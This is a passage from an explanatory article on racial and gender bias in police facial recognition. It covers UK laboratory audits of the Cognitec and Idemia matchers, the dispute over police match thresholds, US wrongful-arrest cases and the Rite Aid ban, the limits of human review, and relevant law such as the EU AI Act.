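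Because the gallery has equal numbers of photographs from each group, these shares also indicate roughly how likely any one photograph from a group is to come up. They don't predict the make-up of real candidate lists, because the national database is not balanced. If it resembles the arrest figures, it contains far more White men than Black women.

Arrest figures also only approximate who appears in probe images. If police arrest one group more readily than its offending would justify, that group will have more photographs in the database and may be searched for more often. An audit of the software cannot show whether this is happening. Finding out would require police to publish who they search for.

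### What the test leaves out

The photographs are much better than most that police have. The photographers retook pictures that were blurred or showed closed eyes, and NPL cropped every image so that the eyes were about 200 pixels apart. The volunteers' pictures all date from 2022, while a real custody photograph may be many years older than the probe.

Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches on the national database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* attributes the low match rate of 2% to poor pictures. This rate from real searches isn't comparable with the 99% TPIR in NPL's test, because many of the people searched for may never have been in custody. But the commissioner did find that a "sizeable portion" of recent custody images were unusable for face matching.

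The test gallery was also about a hundred times smaller than the real one. If the software compares the probe with each photograph separately, an FPIR of 0.2% with 180,000 photographs becomes about 19% with 19 million, by the earlier formula for $N$ comparisons. At a threshold of 0.90, the test produced no false positives in 3,914 searches, but by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 0.08%, which would become about 8% in the national database. These figures are rough because the real mix of groups is different, but the thresholds in NPL's tables can't be read as safe settings for the police.

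People aged 42 to 76 had an FPIR of 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80, compared with 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29. NIST found the opposite pattern, with more false matches among elderly people than among middle-aged adults. The gallery may explain the difference. Three-quarters of its photographs show people aged 40 or under, so an older person has fewer lookalikes of the same age, whereas NIST compares people within the same age group. NPL gives no results by age and ethnicity together. About a quarter of the volunteers were 42 or over, so few of them can have been older Black or Asian people.

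NPL tested only the algorithm, but two people normally check each candidate before the police act on it. These checks might remove most of the false matches or hardly any, and they could narrow or widen the gap between groups.

### The dispute over the threshold

The police knew about the bias long before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of NPL's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. In its own documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias, but also reported that the share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

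Most of the leads lost in that fall would have been false if real probes were as good as NPL's test pictures, because raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 in the test lost only 8% of the genuine matches. But a blurred picture scores lower against everyone, including the right person, so the police may also have lost many genuine matches. They could have found out by following up a sample of the lost leads. Neither figure measures how many of the potential matches were correct.

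The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office summary puts the TPIR at the police's setting at over 99%. In NPL's table, the TPIR is 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the setting was probably 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone. The summary describes the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances" and gives no rates by group.

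The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, responded the day after publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, which she called disappointing given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Police chiefs had by then known of the bias for about 14 months. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local forces, said the police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

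The software was also old. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and had since reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NPL was right to test the version in use, but its results are weak evidence of how Cognitec's current software performs.

### The replacement

The Home Office had already chosen an algorithm from Idemia for a new national matching service. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested it on the same photographs and reported the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The right person came first in all 3,513 searches. Correct matches scored from 3,981 to 18,922, and no wrong person scored above 3,051. Any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 gave no errors of either kind, so the algorithm met the first criterion for equitability.

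Gaps appeared at thresholds outside that range. The table compares the FPIR of the two algorithms by group:

| Algorithm and threshold | Everyone | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Idemia, 2,212 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Idemia, 2,010 | 5.0% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 9.1% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 3.8% |

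Black women still have the highest rate, but the gaps are far smaller than Cognitec's at a similar overall rate. At a threshold of 2,010, the differences by ethnicity were not statistically significant (p = 0.088), though this again partly reflects the number of volunteers. Very strict thresholds caused the algorithm to miss some groups more often than others. At 7,727, it found 95.3% of Black men but only 90.2% of Black women, so the group with the most misses differed from the one in the Cognitec test.

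The perfect range may disappear in real use. A gallery a hundred times larger will contain closer lookalikes, which will raise the highest score for a wrong person. Poor-quality probe images will lower the scores for the right one. Police would then have to accept some errors, and the 2024 dispute suggests that forces would press for a lower threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the recommended settings will draw on NPL's results and other evidence, and the police can consider changing them later "as a matter of operational policy". Repeating the test with real security-camera pictures and a much larger gallery would show whether a setting without significant gaps still exists.

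### Where matters stood in late 2026

The Home Office planned to test the Idemia algorithm in early 2026, and asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces were using face searches. The inspectorate's November 2026 report found that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage. This suggests that forces were still using the Cognitec software for at least part of the inspection.

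The inspectors also found weaknesses in the human checks that NPL had left out of its test. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, and some did too little to confirm a match before acting on it. Users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's account of the inspection. If that figure counts matches in the same way as the 56% in the police chiefs' documents, the share has risen since 2024. Better probe images could explain a rise and would tend to reduce false matches to people in the database, but so could a lower match threshold, which would tend to increase them.

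On 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectors' report, the government announced plans for a law on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. This body could require forces to publish the threshold they use and the error rates for each group at that threshold, which would let outsiders apply NPL's results to the searches police run.

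## What an audit can and cannot show about harm

If police published their threshold and the error rates for each group, outsiders could estimate how often the software lists the wrong person, but not how many people those mistakes hurt. A false match does most of its harm when someone acts on it, and whether anyone does depends on several things besides the software.

### From an error rate to an injured person

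| Step | How it changes the harm | Where to find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who is scanned or searched for | People who never pass a camera can't set off a false alert | Camera locations and search logs |
| Who is in the gallery | Every stored photograph is another chance of a false match | Gallery counts by group |
| Image quality | A blurred or shadowed face can resemble many people | Tests on images from the real cameras |
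| Threshold | A lower one lets more false matches through | The audit |
| Human review | A reviewer can reject a false match or approve it | Tests of reviewers, logs of their decisions |
| Action on a match | An officer may ask for a name or make an arrest | Case files, complaints and lawsuits |

An audit of the software covers the threshold and sometimes image quality. For a live camera, a rough formula for the number of wrongful arrests in one group is

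$$H = S\times F\times R\times A,$$

where $S$ is the number of times the camera scans people in the group, $F$ is the share of those scans that produce a false alert, $R$ is the share of false alerts that a reviewer approves, and $A$ is the share of approved alerts that end in an arrest. The gallery, the images and the threshold all affect $F$.

Suppose $F$ is the same for two groups of equal size. If police scan one group twice as often, reviewers approve twice the share of its false alerts, and officers are twice as likely to make an arrest after an approved alert, that group will have eight times as many wrongful arrests. An audit of $F$ would still find no gap. Conversely, if reviewers catch every false alert, even a large gap in $F$ leads to no wrongful arrests.

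### The watchlist calculation

Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces, 10 of which belong to people on a watchlist. The system finds 90% of those 10 and produces one false alert per 10,000 scans of everyone else. In the second row of the table, the false alert rate is five times as high.

| False alerts per 10,000 scans | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
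| 1 | 9 | About 10 | 47% |
| 5 | 9 | About 50 | 15% |

Because so few of the people walking past are wanted, half of those the system flags are the wrong people, even at an error rate of one in 10,000. At the higher error rate, about six in seven of those flagged are the wrong people.

Suppose 80,000 of the faces belong to group A, which has the lower rate of wrong alerts, and 20,000 belong to group B, which has the higher rate. Group A gets 8 wrong alerts and group B gets 10, so group B receives more than half of the wrong alerts even though it makes up only a fifth of the crowd.

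The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past the cameras. The Metropolitan Police's live cameras, described earlier, produced 2,067 true alerts and 10 false ones from about three million scans. If the false alert rate had been five times as high, the share of correct alerts would have fallen only from 99.5% to 97.6%, but 40 more people would have been wrongly flagged. The share of correct alerts is therefore a poor measure of harm when true alerts are common.

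A false alert rate also applies only to the watchlist it came from, and will usually rise if police make the list longer.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented US wrongful arrests linked to face recognition by March 2026. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports 15 known cases by 10 June, all by police in ten states. Kentucky is not among the ten, so the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio in Florence, Kentucky, probably makes 16. Police arrested him for check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a Jacksonville case that may already be in the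 count.

The true number is probably higher, because cases can take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma was jailed at the request of Maryland police in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026). People who had no alibi, or who pleaded guilty to get out of jail, may never appear on the list.

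These cases don't establish an error rate either. New York police alone made 2,878 arrests after face searches in their first five years of using the technology, according to the federation. A few known mistakes among thousands of arrests could mean that mistakes are rare or that few are discovered.

The federation adds that most of the nine cases involved Black people. That fits the higher false match rates for African Americans in NIST's mugshot tests. The same pattern could also appear if police searched for Black suspects more often, or if the galleries held more photographs of Black people. Telling these explanations apart would require counts of searches and gallery photographs by race.

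In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over a 2018 theft from a watch shop. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that software had matched his driver's license photograph to a man in the shop's security video. A benchmark could have predicted some of what went wrong. The video was poor and the thief's face was in shadow, and a test on similar images would have shown that such searches are unreliable. NIST had also published its results on African Americans a month before the arrest.

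No one could have predicted from a benchmark what the police did with the match. They had no witness to the theft, so they showed the video to an employee of the shop's insurance company, who picked Williams from a photo lineup. The police didn't check his alibi. Williams's lawsuit also alleged that the detective left facts out of the warrant application and that Detroit had no policy on face recognition at the time, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

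**Porcha Woodruff.** The fullest official account of any of these cases is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). In February 2023 a Detroit detective asked for a face search using stills from a gas station video that showed a woman suspected in a carjacking. The software returned 73 candidates, and an investigator chose Woodruff. An analyst reviewed that choice and a manager confirmed it.

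Another detective then put an eight-year-old mugshot of Woodruff into a photo lineup, and the victim picked it. Police arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. The detective in charge realized on seeing her that she couldn't be the woman in the video, but was told the warrant was still valid. Woodruff was questioned and arraigned before her release that evening, and went to hospital with contractions. A court dismissed the charges nearly three weeks later.

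Police were looking for only one woman, so at least 72 of the 73 candidates had to be wrong, which is clear without a benchmark. A test of the matcher might have shown a higher false match rate for Black women. But with a list this long, the outcome depended mainly on how people chose from it. The use of the old photograph, the arrest of a visibly pregnant woman and her hours in custody after the detective had seen the mistake also resulted from police conduct.

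**Christopher Gatlin.** Police in St. Louis arrested Gatlin for a brutal assault on a security guard. (The federation dates the arrest to 2020 and the ACLU of Florida to August 2021.) He spent 17 months in jail, and it took two years to clear his name. Police had searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Testing the system on such images could have shown police that they should not run the search. But it would not have revealed that police would steer the guard toward identifying Gatlin, which they later admitted was improper.

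Robert Dillon's case shows the effect of a very large gallery. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. A search of grainy video stills returned Dillon, who lives more than 300 miles away, with a similarity score of 93%. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the system runs Idemia algorithms.

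The Florida database, also called FACES but unrelated to the Berlin photographs, held over 38.5 million images in 2022. Even with a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, a search of that many images would produce about 38 false matches. In the UK test, an Idemia algorithm made no errors across a range of thresholds, but the pictures were clear and the gallery was about 200 times smaller. An officer could easily misread the 93% score as the probability that Dillon was the right man.

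Dillon blames the investigator for most of what followed. Dillon's complaint alleges that the warrant application left out both a license plate search that had not found Dillon's vehicles in the area and a statement that the suspect was a regular customer at the restaurant. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

Some failures have nothing to do with how well software matches faces. The federation describes a detective who got no results from a poor security image, thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, and searched with a picture of Harrelson instead.

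People in groups with low error rates can also be harmed. Closing the gap in error rates between Black and White people would not have helped Angela Lipps, a White grandmother from Tennessee. She spent nearly six months in jail after a facial recognition mistake linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million.

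### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. Staff in hundreds of stores followed, confronted or searched customers because of the system's alerts, and sometimes called the police. They searched one girl who was 11 years old. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

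According to the Federation of American Scientists, two things made this worse for customers who weren't White. Rite Aid put the system mainly in neighborhoods where most people were not White, so those customers were scanned more. Stores in mostly Black and Asian areas also had higher false positive rates. Moving some cameras to other neighborhoods would have changed how often these customers were scanned, but not the difference in false positive rates.

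The matcher may not have been the only cause of the higher rates. Rite Aid's gallery contained low-quality images, which can match equally poor pictures of other people. If some stores had more of these images or worse cameras, their customers would have had more false alerts even with a matcher that treated every group alike.

Rite Aid could have learned much more about how the system would work with its own cameras and gallery from a trial in a few stores than from a vendor's results on mugshots. Staff could have recorded every alert without approaching anyone, and someone could have checked the pictures afterwards. According to the FTC's complaint, the company didn't test the system's accuracy before or after introducing it, had no procedure for tracking false alerts, and didn't warn employees that false alerts could happen. Rite Aid could have partly foreseen the bad matches by testing,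 but it was also responsible for the decision to confront customers without checking the matches.

### Whether human reviewers correct errors

Police forces and vendors often answer concerns about false matches by pointing out that a person checks the result. One commentator quoted by the federation says it is "stunningly easy" to design rules that remove most of the risk, such as requiring extra confirmation before anyone relies on a match.

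The federation's summary of the research is much less encouraging. Software tends to fail on pairs of faces that people also find difficult, and people miss many of its errors. Current systems are more accurate than the typical person, so adding a person's judgement can make the result worse than the software's alone. It can also improve the result, but it is hard to predict when.

Professional facial examiners also make mistakes, with average error rates of about 30% on simulated face searches, according to the ACLU of Florida. Those averages don't show how often the examiners approved the wrong person, the error that can lead to an arrest.

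Reviewers may also widen the gap between groups, because people have more difficulty telling apart faces of other races. If a matcher returns five times as many false candidates for one group as for another, and reviewers approve those candidates at twice the rate, they will approve ten times as many false candidates for that group.

After the Williams case, Detroit introduced a policy requiring three independent sign-offs, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Three people reviewed the search that led to Woodruff, and all of them approved the wrong woman. The second and third reviewers may have been influenced by the first. All three also had the same difficulty, because they were comparing the same two pictures of faces that look alike.

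A witness can make the same mistake as the software. The software selects a candidate who looks like the culprit, and police then fill the rest of the lineup with people who look like the candidate. An innocent candidate will therefore usually resemble the culprit more than anyone else in the lineup does. The ACLU of Florida reports that in more than half of the 15 known cases, a witness picked the software's false match from a photo lineup.

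An invented example shows how little such a pick can be worth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the candidate from a face search is the culprit. Witnesses pick the culprit from a lineup 60% of the time, and pick any particular innocent person 10% of the time. If the witness picks the candidate, the chance of guilt rises to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.6}{0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.1}=60\%.$$

But if witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, the chance rises only to 23%, even though the officer sees the same identification in both cases.

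So extra confirmation helps if it comes from something other than the face. Woodruff's pregnancy, the absence of Dillon's vehicles and Osorio's whereabouts when the check was presented were all evidence of this kind. A 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit requires Detroit police to have independent and reliable evidence before they put a candidate from a face search into a lineup, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*.

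Rules on how police use face recognition matches prevent harm only if officers follow them. New York police must treat a match as an investigative lead, yet they arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the victim's first description of the suspect. According to a complaint described in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, an officer in Reno, Nevada, testified that an arrest based on face recognition required corroboration and that there had been none.

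Review failed in all these cases. When a reviewer rejects a false match, nobody is arrested and there is usually nothing to report, so wrongful arrests can't show how often review works. An auditor could measure that directly by giving trained reviewers candidate lists with known answers, including many lists that don't contain the right person. Comparing the reviewers' decisions with and without the similarity score would show how much the score influences them. The test would need enough faces from each group to measure wrong approvals separately for each group.

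### What police field data show by group

Few official figures break down false alerts by ethnicity, but the Metropolitan Police's figures for live cameras do. The force reported that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black.

Even with only ten false alerts, chance is a poor explanation if the crowds resembled London, where Black people made up 13.5% of residents in the 2021 census. If each false alert had a 13.5% chance of falling on a Black person, eight or more out of ten would do so about four times in a million.

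But the crowds may not have resembled London's population. Police choose where to put the cameras, and if half the people scanned were Black, the probability would be about 5%. The watchlist could also have skewed the result, as the mugshots may have done in the Rekognition test. The figures are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show how much of the result was due to the matcher rather than the watchlist or the choice of location. To work that out, the force would need to publish the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and an estimate of the crowds' make-up, perhaps from a count by observers at a sample of deployments.

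Police can find out how many wanted people the cameras miss by running a controlled test during the deployment, in which volunteers whose pictures are on the watchlist walk through the crowd.

The UK test showed that, in searches of stored photographs, the mix of people police search for can affect who gets falsely listed more than the software's bias does. Field reports should therefore give the number of searches, candidates, approvals, arrests and mistaken arrests for each group. The Williams settlement requires Detroit to do something similar for past cases by auditing every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. Such a review could find wrongful arrests that never reached the news.

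### Whether equal accuracy would be enough

Many critics of face recognition would object to it even if its error rates were the same for every group. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers the technology too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not" (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). Robert Williams welcomed Detroit's new rules but told reporters he would rather the police did not use face recognition at all.

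One argument for this position is that accurate surveillance can be unjust, so a better audit result does not always mean less harm. The federation reports that face recognition has been used widely in China to monitor the Uyghur population. A matcher that made fewer mistakes on Uyghur faces would make that surveillance more effective. Software that infers people's ethnicity or sexual orientation can also expose them to persecution when the inference is correct.

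Another argument is that equal error rates don't produce equal numbers of errors when police watch some people more than others. Suppose a city has 800,000 residents in group A and 200,000 in group B, and the cameras scan 50,000 people from each. The table shows the number of wrong alerts at two false alert rates for group B.

| | Group A | Group B, equal rate | Group B, fivefold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
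| False alerts per 10,000 scans | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong alerts | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Wrong alerts per million residents | 6 | 25 | 125 |

Even when the system has equal error rates for both groups, a resident in group B is four times as likely as one in group A to be wrongly flagged. A developer can't fix this disparity, because it comes from where the police put the cameras.

The same table supports the usual reply, because giving group B the same rate as group A prevents 20 of its 25 wrong alerts. People who object to the cameras on other grounds can still want to prevent those 20 alerts. The UK comparison of Cognitec and Idemia suggests that the people who choose the software and its threshold can often narrow the gap without waiting for agreement on policing.

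Better accuracy can still lead to more wrong alerts if it encourages more use. If a developer halves the false alert rate and police then scan three times as many people, wrong alerts rise by half. A police force that already uses the software should prefer a version with smaller accuracy gaps between groups. But a city council that hasn't yet decided whether to use it may treat a good audit as approval of the whole project, when the auditor only tested the matcher. Scanning crowds at all needs a separate justification.

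### What the law requires

Few laws require anyone to measure error rates by group. The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act, which classifies emotion recognition and most systems that identify people remotely as high-risk. Providers of these systems must test them on sufficiently representative data and check the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Their technical documentation must state the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which it is intended to be used. The Act doesn't set a maximum gap in accuracy between groups or prescribe a metric. This high-risk category excludes one-to-one verification, such as unlocking a phone.

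The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for this category.

For remote identification, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border agencies. Relying on this check is risky, since a second and third reviewer missed the mistake in Woodruff's case.

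The EU AI Act bans some uses regardless of accuracy, reflecting the view that some classification and surveillance is harmful even when it works. Since February 2025 it has prohibited software that infers emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and software that uses biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. It also bans live face searches by police in public places, with exceptions that include looking for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes.

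In Britain, public bodies have a duty under equality law to check whether their software is biased. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by Ed Bridges that South Wales Police had broken this duty by not doing enough to find out whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. A police force can therefore break the law by failing to check, even if a later test finds no gap between groups.

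The United States has no general federal law that requires demographic testing, and NIST's tests are voluntary. But Washington State's agencies must require vendors to let independent testers check face recognition services for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups. This lets outsiders test the product that customers get.

Most American rules on facial recognition limit how police use a match. At least twenty jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have banned police from using the technology, according to the ACLU of Florida. Maryland allows police to use it only for certain serious crimes, and Montana and Utah require a warrant. Detroit and Indiana prohibit arrests based only on a match followed by a photo lineup.

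The courts have not settled how much an officer may rely on a match. Michigan Public (2025) reports that a federal judge ruled for the detective in Woodruff's case without a trial in August 2025, and that Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal. In November 2026 another federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit continue. ID Tech reports that the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and refused at this stage to give the detective the immunity that often protects officials from lawsuits.

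Neither case depended on an error rate for a demographic group, but such a rate could still be useful evidence. If the system had a high false match rate for the suspect's group at the threshold and gallery size the police used, an officer would need stronger evidence from elsewhere before making an arrest.
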